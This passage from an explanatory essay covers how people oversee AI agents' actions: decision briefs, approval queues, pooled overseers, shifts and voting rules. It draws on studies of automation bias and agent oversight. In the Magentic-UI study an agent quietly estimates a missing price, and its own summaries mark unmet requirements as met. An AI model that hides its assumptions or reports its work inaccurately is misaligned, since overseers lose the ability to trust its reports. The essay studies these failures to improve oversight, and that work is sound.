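Averages like these don't show how people do when the assistant is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), another Microsoft trial, measured this. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. One group worked alone. Another saw the emails in an order set by an AI agent, along with the agent's verdict and a short justification for each. A third group got the same order but didn't know that an AI was involved. For each analyst, Bono planted one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared, with a plausible justification.

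In the main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this figure assumes that the agent closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to that and only 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and justifications, the part that resembles a brief. When analysts went through the whole queue, those with the agent took 51 seconds per email and those without it took 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

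The verdicts did change people's answers. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict cleared 86 per cent of the harmless emails that it had correctly cleared, compared with 65 per cent for the control group. But 46 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the planted malicious email, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. The pay scheme rewarded speed as well as accuracy, which may have encouraged them to accept the agent's answer. Bono concludes that people might as well not review the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That may be sensible for junk mail, but the agent would then be filtering those emails itself instead of briefing a person who decides.

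A brief can also save time without recommending anything. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects the most relevant information about a security alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack. With it, accuracy rose from 65 to 87 per cent and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The 13 participants were not security analysts, so experts might gain less. A version that exchanged information with users over several rounds brought no such improvement, which suggests that an overseer in a hurry should get the material all at once.

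### Three studies of how people check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check what an AI agent has done. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

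In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked them using the ordinary log. The person and the agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in 5 of 10. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

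The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
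|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the differences. But participants' comments help explain why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. In the aquarium task, a reasonable process is to open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. An agent that makes up the child's price can follow the same steps, so a summary of the steps looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A list of assumptions can include "child's ticket price estimated", so the reader knows to check that price.

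Participants also took the mere presence of evidence as a reason to trust an answer. However, they disliked not seeing the process at all, and they went back to the full log more often with the list of requirements than with the other summaries. This probably accounts for some of the extra time.

For the third study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full log, so that clicking an item brought up the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

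Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). But overall accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct with the new display and 35 with the old one (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers.

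Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display than with the old one, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (g = 0.85). With the old display, participants who accepted a right answer were much more confident (5.0) than those who accepted a wrong one, but with the new display the two groups were about equally confident (4.7 and 4.8). This could matter a good deal for approvals, because overseers who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to ask for more evidence or call a colleague.

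One likely cause is that the display repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. An AI-written brief has the same weakness whenever the AI that made the mistake also writes the list of checks.

With so few participants, these results are only suggestive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes it. The interval for accuracy is −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display might be quite helpful or somewhat harmful. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which an engineer deciding whether to disconnect a server doesn't have time to do. This may have hidden a difference between the displays.

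### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The best-known tests of AI-written options are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In these, software teams spend two weeks building AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Planners call each proposed plan a course of action.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. According to a general quoted in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025), human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. But in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop), the colonel in charge said the machines were 16 times faster,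 so the speed-up clearly depends a great deal on what is measured.

AI tools can also produce more options than a person has time to review. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an official account, reports that two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. People will look at only the first few, so the AI's ranking decides which options they see.

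Henley also reports that the tools were about as accurate as people, although only about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid. The general said the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a proposal to use a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. A plan like this can look complete, and an overseer will catch the mistake only if they think of the weather without the brief prompting them.

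In the third experiment, human planners took about 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But the humans worked at a disadvantage. The Air Force deliberately put them under time pressure and gave them unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of background, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains. The company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted all the data for its software.

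These results mostly measure how fast a machine can write plans, so they provide little evidence about approval latency. In the hospital example, the AI already prepares its request in 5 seconds. To assess approval, we would need to know how long a commander takes to choose among the plans and how often the commander picks a bad one, but the published accounts don't include either figure.

An experiment in May 2026 that combined several of the tools comes closer. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says one assignment had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and a week later they could do five or six in that time with the AI. The team had also had a week's practice by then, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported on the event in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The colonel in charge compared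 the AI to a good staff officer who packages the options for the general. Unlike Lerch, the colonel wanted several options rather than a single proposal.

It is also unclear how time pressure changes the use of a brief. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff said they found AI-gathered context particularly useful when short of time, but this is only their impression. The third DASH experiment put people under stress, Bono paid analysts partly for speed, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set a soft limit of five minutes per answer, but none of these studies compared a short deadline with a long one.

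### Two briefs for the hospital

Here are two invented briefs for the medication-order server. The shorter one follows Lerch's advice and only recommends:

> Urgent, 03:07. An intruder has very probably taken over the medication-order server. Recommended action: disconnect the server now. The wards can use paper orders until it is safe to reconnect. Approve or reject?

The longer one sets out the evidence, the assumptions and the strongest case against the recommendation:

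> **Decision needed at 03:07.** Should we disconnect the medication-order server?
>
> **Situation.** At 02:51 an unfamiliar account logged in to the server as administrator. At 02:58 it copied the password file. At 03:04 it tried to log in to the pharmacy server and failed.
>
> **Evidence.** We have three log entries (tap to open the originals) but not the supplier's own records.
>
> **Assumptions.** No maintenance is under way tonight (the calendar shows none). The wards can work from the medication lists they printed at 22:00.
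>
> **Option A. Disconnect the server.** This shuts the intruder out of it, but the wards lose electronic orders for about 40 minutes, and some doses may come late or twice.
>
> **Option B. Block only the unfamiliar account.** The wards keep their orders, but the intruder may already have other passwords.
>
> **Option C. Phone the supplier first.** This takes about 5 minutes, during which an intruder could reach another machine.
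>
> **Recommendation.** I recommend option A. I estimate an 85 per cent chance that there is an intruder.
>
> **Strongest case against.** The supplier looks after both servers, and its backup routine copies password files. It also worked at night under a new account in March without telling anyone. If it is doing so again, option A puts patients at risk needlessly.

The first brief has 33 words and the second has 202. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, they take about 8 and 50 seconds to read. The longer brief therefore makes the hospital wait 42 seconds more, about 5 per cent of the 800-second wait in the earlier example, or a fifth of the 200-second wait with an overseer already at a desk. The engineer may also take longer to judge the longer brief, since it contains more to weigh.

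Those 42 seconds give the engineer a chance to catch a mistake. Someone who reads only the short brief can't tell that the AI never contacted the supplier. An engineer who reads the long one may know that the supplier never uses the maintenance calendar, which would make the AI's main reason for ruling out maintenance worthless. The university's analysts had the same sort of local knowledge about student tunnels.

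But even the long brief leaves out the option of keeping the server connected to the wards while blocking its connections to every other machine. Nurses would still have their medication orders, and the intruder would find it much harder to spread, though they could still tamper with the orders. An experienced engineer might think of this during the afternoon, but at 3 a.m., with three options already on the screen, it's easy to just pick one of them.

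The hospital can also improve the long brief without making the wait longer. While the engineer wakes up and logs in, the AI can ask the supplier's night desk whether anyone is working on the server and put the answer at the top of the brief.

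## Pooled overseers and round-the-clock rotations

Even the best brief goes unread while the engineer is asleep. The hospital would save six minutes if an overseer were already at a desk when the request came, but few hospitals can pay someone to sit there all night for a request that may never come. Several hospitals can share the cost by sending their requests to one group of overseers, which also shortens the queue.

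### Why one queue is faster than four

Suppose four overseers each serve their own hospital. Each overseer gets 24 requests an hour and spends an average of 2 minutes on a request, so is busy 80 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example with one overseer, requests wait an average of 8 minutes. At any moment, one overseer may have five requests waiting while another has none. If all four take requests from a single queue, no overseer is idle while a request waits.

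The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the size of this effect for telephone exchanges in 1917. The Erlang C formula gives the probability $C$ that a new request finds every overseer busy:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}} \qquad W = C\cdot\frac{s}{c-a}$$

Here $c$ is the number of overseers and $s$ is the average time per request. The workload $a$ is the number of requests per minute times $s$, and it equals the average number of busy overseers. The index $k$ runs from 0 to $c-1$, and $c!$ means $c$ multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. The average wait $W$ is the chance that a request has to wait, multiplied by the average wait among requests that do.

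The four hospitals together send 1.6 requests a minute, so $a$ is 1.6 × 2, or 3.2. The sum in the denominator is 1 + 3.2 + 5.12 + 5.46, or 14.78. The numerator is 4.37 × 5, or 21.85. So $C$ is 21.85/(14.78 + 21.85), about 0.6, and the average wait is 0.6 × 2/0.8, or 1.5 minutes.

| Arrangement | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Idle overseers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate queues, 80% busy | 80% | 8 min | 0.8 |
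| Four pooled, 80% busy | 60% | 1.5 min | 0.8 |
| Ten pooled, 80% busy | 41% | 25 s | 2 |
| Four pooled, 50% busy | 17% | 10 s | 2 |

Pooling the four overseers reduces the chance that a request has to wait only from 80 to 60 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the queue moving faster. Requests that have to wait are delayed by 10 minutes on average behind a single overseer, but by 2.5 minutes when four share the queue.

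Short waits require some overseers to be idle. The two fastest arrangements in the table each have two overseers free on average, which leaves the pool of ten 80 per cent busy but the pool of four only 50 per cent busy. A large security company can therefore offer quick answers more cheaply than a small one. Some waits are also much longer than the average. In the pool of four at 80 per cent busy, about one request in twelve waits more than five minutes, although the pool can still let urgent requests go first.

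### When requests arrive together

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently. An attack on many targets breaks this assumption because one cause produces all the requests.

If 100 requests arrive at once for ten overseers, and each takes 2 minutes, the last is finished after 20 minutes. The average request waits 9 minutes before anyone opens it, compared with 25 seconds in ordinary traffic. New requests also keep arriving, at four a minute if utilisation is 80 per cent. The overseers can finish five a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only one a minute and takes more than an hour and a half to clear.

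Pooling still helps during a burst of requests. Four pooled overseers would finish the eleven requests from the attacked customers in 9 minutes, while one engineer would need 33. But the pool would need 50 overseers to finish 100 two-minute requests within 4 minutes, and on an ordinary day it has work for only eight.

Driverless cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But if 147,000 cars needed an operator at once, there would be nearly eight cars for each operator, and the last car would wait more than half an hour even with every operator on duty.

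*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many operators a fleet of driverless taxis would need if requests came in groups. In its most extreme setting, with a relative batch size of 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needs at most one operator per taxi. This shows only that pooling would need no more operators than giving each taxi its own, and a smaller fleet facing bursts of that size might save nothing by sharing operators.

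One advantage of a burst with a single cause is that the requests may all depend on the same question. If an attacker is exploiting printing software that 100 customers run, one overseer can establish that the attack is real and tell the other nine. They still have to judge how each disconnection would affect the customer, but they don't have to examine the same evidence 100 times.

The answers can also go out of date. In the blog post *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Queue, and Queues Have Dynamics*, the programmer Pan suggests giving each request a deadline, after which the system rejects it or sends it back to the AI. At the hospital, an AI that gets its approval after 20 minutes should at least check that the intruder is still on the medication server.

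### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies already run pools much like these. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to a remote centre, where an available agent answers. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), however, its cars stay in control while they wait, can reject the agent's advice, and resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies.

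In November 2023, the General Motors company Cruise published figures on remote assistance for its driverless cars, which it had just taken off the road after one injured a pedestrian. Remote sessions took up 2 to 4 per cent of driving time, and there was one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). At those rates, sessions would fill 30 to 80 per cent of an agent's time. The actual workload was lower because the cars resolved many sessions before an agent looked at them.

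Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reports that Cruise also told CNBC its agents answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within 3 seconds. This measures the time until an agent responds, not until the car can move on. Cruise's chief executive wrote that the company was deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of demand, and that he expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car. Erlang's formula supports that expectation for ordinary request traffic, but not when most of the fleet needs help at once.

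Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest operator in the United States, uses far fewer people per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, whereas Cruise counted only cars on the road. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 to one abroad. The average answer, including the time the agent takes to read and decide, takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter.

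Waymo has not published the exact average or the longest delay. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often their agents step in, so outsiders can't work out how busy the 70 agents are. The fleet has also grown since. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October.

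Waymo's pool had fallen badly behind on requests a few months before the company published those staffing figures. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

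According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by the city's December power outage, and Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages there. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary appears to count stoppages, not cars, since many cars stopped more than once.

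If all 800 cars had asked for help at once, each of the 70 agents would have had about 11 requests. At 10 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about two minutes, and at 30 seconds, nearly six. The agents also had to help the rest of Waymo's fleet. The hotline for emergency services became overloaded too, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

It is usually safe for a single car to stand still until an agent answers, but when hundreds did so in the same streets, they blocked fire engines and each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that someone may have to free blocked cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Pooled overseers could make a similar mistake in a hospital. One might approve disconnecting the medication server because the wards can look up doses on the pharmacy server, while a colleague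 approves disconnecting the pharmacy server. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they would leave the wards without either server.

Waymo first tried to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the city that it was setting up a way to prioritise problems, but declined to say when it would increase its capacity. Zoox, a competitor, monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them or put fewer taxis on the road. A network defender can also call in more people, but can't control how fast attacks arrive. Letting the AI settle more questions itself would be a form of filtering.

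### Keeping a seat filled at all hours

A week has 168 hours. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, puts its remote specialists on 12-hour shifts, with three days on duty one week and four the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one seat around the clock takes four people before allowing for absences. With a 40-hour week, and people away for 15 per cent of the year through leave, sickness and training, it takes about five. A pool with four overseers on duty at all times needs about 20 people, and a pool with ten needs about 50.

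Ten hospitals that share a single seat would each pay for about half an employee. If each hospital sends one request an hour, the overseer is busy a third of the time and requests wait an average of one minute. A regional health service could easily run such an arrangement. But the whole queue stops when the overseer takes a break, and if all ten hospitals were attacked at once, the last one would wait about 20 minutes.

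The cheaper choice is to keep people on call while they sleep at home. It takes them minutes to wake up and log in, and they also think badly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. In *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance*, Bruck and Pisani (1999) woke 12 people with a fire alarm and had them direct a simulated firefighting operation. Their performance fell to as little as 51 per cent of its normal level in the first three minutes, and could still be 20 per cent below normal after half an hour.

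That was a small laboratory experiment, and an engineer may do better on a familiar system. Still, the hospital's engineer reads and judges the brief between six and nine minutes after the phone rings, when some of the effect probably remains. An overseer on watch would be faster and more alert. On-call staff are more useful as a reserve. If two people on watch handle the first requests in a burst, colleagues at home have time to wake up properly before taking over the rest.

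Overseers who are awake can still lose attention. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 25 per cent in the second. An overseer's job is easier in one respect, because an alarm can announce each request in the queue. Waymo's agents likewise answer questions instead of watching the cars continuously. But the overseer still has to notice the rare bad request among many good ones without an alarm to identify it.

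Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, combined studies of industrial accidents and found about 30 per cent more risk on night shifts than on morning shifts. Twelve-hour shifts carried about a quarter more risk than eight-hour ones. These figures may not carry over to approving requests, which is very different from operating a machine, but they are a reason to be wary of long night shifts for overseers.

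A pool in several time zones can avoid some night work, since 3 a.m. in Michigan is mid-afternoon in Manila. Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, with about half of its agents in the US and half in the Philippines, though it also lists a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Pooling also makes tiredness easier to manage. Waymo's agents can log out when they feel tired, and the system passes their work to someone else, whereas an engineer who is a hospital's only overseer has no one to take over.

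Information can also be lost at each change of shift. The next overseer may not learn that a supplier is working on the server or that a colleague rejected the same request an hour earlier. Good handovers can make a large difference. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) reports that medical errors fell by 23 per cent after junior doctors at nine children's hospitals were trained to hand over patients in a fixed format, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Waymo's shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves time for a proper handover. Twelve-hour shifts need two handovers a day instead of three, but they also tire overseers more, so a manager has to weigh lost information against fatigue.

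### When pooling backfires

Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) point out that the standard case for pooling assumes identical jobs and servers (here, the overseers). But a pooled overseer who is new to the hospital may need more time than a colleague with ten years there to find out what the medication server does and who depends on it. Experts interviewed for *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) likewise thought that a remote driver needs a short setup time before taking over a truck, and the simulation allows up to three minutes for this.

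Even a few extra seconds per request matter in a busy pool. In the example with four pooled overseers, an extra 15 seconds per request raises utilisation from 80 to 90 per cent and the average wait from 1.5 minutes to 4.4. With 20 extra seconds, the wait is 7.5 minutes, and pooling loses nearly all its advantage over separate queues. With 30, the backlog grows without limit. A brief that explains the local situation may therefore reduce waiting time by much more than it reduces reading time.

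The best-known evidence against pooling comes from *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013), a study of 231,081 visits to an emergency department in northern California. At first, patients waited in a common queue and were assigned a doctor only once they had a bed. In August 2008, part of the department began assigning each patient a doctor at triage, before a bed was free. Each doctor there also managed a separate group of beds.

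The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* reports that the average stay fell by 17 per cent and the average wait by 9 per cent, compared with a control group. For a patient of medium severity, the stay was 39 minutes shorter and the wait 4 minutes shorter. The 2013 draft reported a 10 per cent reduction in the stay, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis. The researchers checked whether doctors had achieved the reduction by giving worse care and ruled this out.

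Song and colleagues think doctors worked faster because they could see their own patients waiting and could move them along, for instance by making sure a scan happened promptly. Doctors in the common queue had a reason to slow down, since finishing early got them another patient and slowing down near the end of a shift left the next one to a colleague. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work.

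This result probably carries over only in part. Patients stay for hours, and a doctor can do a lot to shorten that, while an overseer spends 2 minutes on a request and has little time to save. The department also divided patients evenly among its doctors under both systems, so the next free doctor didn't always take the next case from the common queue. But an overseer in a pool could easily linger over a simple request so that a colleague gets the difficult one behind it. Unlike a doctor, the overseer also doesn't have to face the nurses the next morning after a wrong decision.

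How managers measure overseers matters too. Song and colleagues cite a study of call centres in which agents took longer over each call when they had little to do, because their contract rewarded them for staying busy. An approval pool that needs idle people to keep waits short should not pay them for staying busy. They also cite a bank whose employees skipped steps in approving loans when they had too much work. An approval pool that did the same would have short approval times despite incomplete reviews.

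A compromise is to send each request first to an overseer who knows the hospital, and to anyone else only if that person is busy. This keeps most of the speed of a shared queue, and it gives each hospital someone who feels responsible for it. Strict specialisation loses more of that speed because fewer overseers can take each request. If only four of ten overseers may decide about medication servers, those requests have a pool of four. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that kind of question, and only its American team handles the most complex ones.

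## Several people judging the same request

A pool normally gives each request to one person, but it can also send a request to several approvers in parallel. This can make the answer either faster or more reliable, depending on how the pool combines their replies. Under a first-answer rule, whoever replies first decides. With three approvers, a majority rule requires two to agree, and a unanimity rule lets the AI act only if all three say yes.

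### How long each rule takes

Suppose three approvers each take 3 minutes on average, and their times follow an exponential distribution. With three people working, answers arrive three times as fast as from one, so the first comes after 1 minute on average. An exponential distribution has no memory, which means that someone who has already spent a minute on the request still needs another 3 on average. The two remaining approvers therefore produce the next answer 1.5 minutes later, and the last person takes 3 minutes more. For $n$ approvers with an average time $s$, answer number $k$ arrives after

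$$T_k = s\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-k+1}\right)$$

With three approvers, the first, second and third answers arrive after an average of 1, 2.5 and 5.5 minutes. If approval must be unanimous, it takes 5.5 minutes, but a single no is enough to reject. A majority rule needs only the first two answers if they agree. If they disagree on about one request in five, a decision takes about 3 minutes on average, hardly longer than asking one person.

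These times are too optimistic because nobody can judge a request before reading it. In the hospital example, the engineer needs 1 minute to read and 2 to judge. If reading takes everyone exactly a minute and only the judging time varies, extra approvers help much less.

| Answer | All 3 minutes vary | 1 minute of reading, 2 minutes vary |
|---|---|---|
| First of three | 1 min | 1 min 40 s |
| Second of three | 2 min 30 s | 2 min 40 s |
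| Third of three | 5 min 30 s | 4 min 40 s |
| First of ten | 18 s | 1 min 12 s |

Even with a hundred approvers, the first answer would take more than a minute. Using the first answer also gives hasty approvers more influence. If one of three people approves everything within ten seconds without reading it, that person decides every request.

A first-answer rule is more useful when people might not answer at all. If each engineer on call has a one in five chance of sleeping through a call, a hospital with one engineer gets no answer on a fifth of nights. With three engineers, that falls to less than one night in a hundred. But all three answer on only about half of nights, so a unanimity rule would often leave the AI waiting until morning.

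### How often each rule makes a mistake

Suppose each approver wrongly approves one bad request in ten, and their mistakes are independent. The first-answer rule then approves 10 per cent of bad requests, provided fast approvers are as careful as slow ones. Majority rule approves a bad request if two or all three approvers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. Under unanimity, all three have to be wrong, which happens for one bad request in a thousand.

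However, requiring unanimity also blocks good requests. If each of the three people wrongly rejects one good request in ten, at least one of them will reject a given good request 27 per cent of the time. The hospital would then leave an intruder connected in more than a quarter of the cases where it should disconnect the server. A majority vote would wrongly reject only 2.8 per cent of good requests.

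A first-answer rule should also treat the first no as final. If the AI may keep asking until someone says yes, three approvers let through 27 per cent of bad requests, far more than one approver would.

Two-person rules, such as those for launching nuclear weapons, also guard against a person who acts in bad faith. This matters in network defence because the intruder may have stolen an overseer's password. Under a first-answer rule, an intruder with one stolen account can approve or reject any request by answering first. If approval must be unanimous, the intruder can't approve anything alone but can block every request. If a majority of three overseers decides, the other two can outvote the intruder either way, as long as they agree with each other.

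### When everyone is wrong for the same reason

Approvers who read the same brief are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose the brief misleads all three approvers on 5 per cent of bad requests, and on the rest each approver has an independent 5 per cent chance of error. Each approver then errs on just under 10 per cent of bad requests, and about half of those errors have a shared cause. If $q$ is the group's error rate when the brief is sound, its total error rate is 0.05 + 0.95$q$. If two of the three must approve a request, $q$ is about 0.7 per cent, and if all three must approve it, $q$ is close to zero.

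| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent errors | Bad requests approved, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 9.8% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The shared cause makes a unanimous error about fifty times more likely, and adding approvers can't bring the error rate below 5 per cent. Improving the brief would help more. If it misled people on only 1 per cent of bad requests, a single approver would err on about 6 per cent of them, almost as low a rate as a majority vote of three approvers with the worse brief.

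Engineers know this problem from machines with backup parts. In 1982 all four engines of a Boeing 747 stopped when it flew through volcanic ash. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), a paper on safety-critical systems, distinguishes this kind of failure, which has a common cause, from a cascade, in which one part's failure causes another's. Approvers can fail in both ways. A misleading brief can lead several of them to the same mistake, and one approver's mistaken yes can spread when colleagues see it and copy it.

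The usual mathematical argument for asking more people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that secret voting isn't enough to make errors independent, because people who never speak to each other may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, suggest that errors are linked in this way in every courtroom, because jurors see the evidence but not the crime, so misleading evidence can affect all of them.

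When misleading evidence makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists rated only 20 per cent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI had suggested the wrong rating. If three such readers voted and their errors were otherwise independent, at least two would be right only about 10 per cent of the time.

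### Does a second person check the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two people resist it better than one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs, with a computer aid that told them which buttons to press. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions. Participants followed 3.25 of them on average, and pairs did no better than people working alone.

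If both members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped a wrong instruction, pairs should have followed fewer than two of the six. But only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The experiment is therefore more like two people looking at one approval screen than three people voting separately.

One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which can lead to the same social loafing as in a shared queue. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's performance to count checked less often than people working alone, and each found 25 per cent fewer failures. The two partners together did no better than one person.

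A 25 per cent drop in the share of failures each person finds wouldn't normally cancel the whole benefit of a partner. Someone who finds 60 per cent of failures alone would personally find 45 per cent in a pair, and two such people would together find about 70 per cent if their misses were independent. Perhaps the partners tended to miss the same failures, or people working alone already found nearly all of them. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. An approval pool could get this effect with little extra effort by reviewing each person's answers separately.

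If approvers who count on their colleagues wrongly approve 20 per cent of bad requests instead of 10, a majority of three wrongly approves 10.4 per cent of them, slightly more than one careful person would. If all three must approve, the rate is still below 1 per cent, as long as their errors are independent.

Hiding a colleague's answer may also help. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, alone or as one of two inspectors. Second inspectors who could see a colleague's marks spent 7 seconds per image, while first inspectors spent 9. Even so, in the last part of the experiment, pairs found 6 of 9 targets on average, while people working alone found 3. Hiding the marks made little difference to the pairs' results.

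But in earlier experiments that Cymek describes, second inspectors who had other tasks to do at the same time checked much less when they saw a reliable colleague's ratings. An overseer with more requests waiting is in a similar position. Cymek also cites interviews with hospital staff about double-checking drug doses, which suggest that people may skip the check when time is short or defer to someone senior. Both are likely during an attack.

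### Double reading in radiology

Breast screening provides the largest real-world evidence on having two people judge the same case. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one independently, and either could call the woman back for more tests, so an all-clear required both to agree. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found another 82 but also raised 530 more false alarms.

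By the end of follow-up, doctors had found 866 cancers in all, so the first reader had caught 71 per cent. An equally good and fully independent second reader should have caught 71 per cent of the remaining 250, or about 178. The actual second readers caught fewer than half that many.

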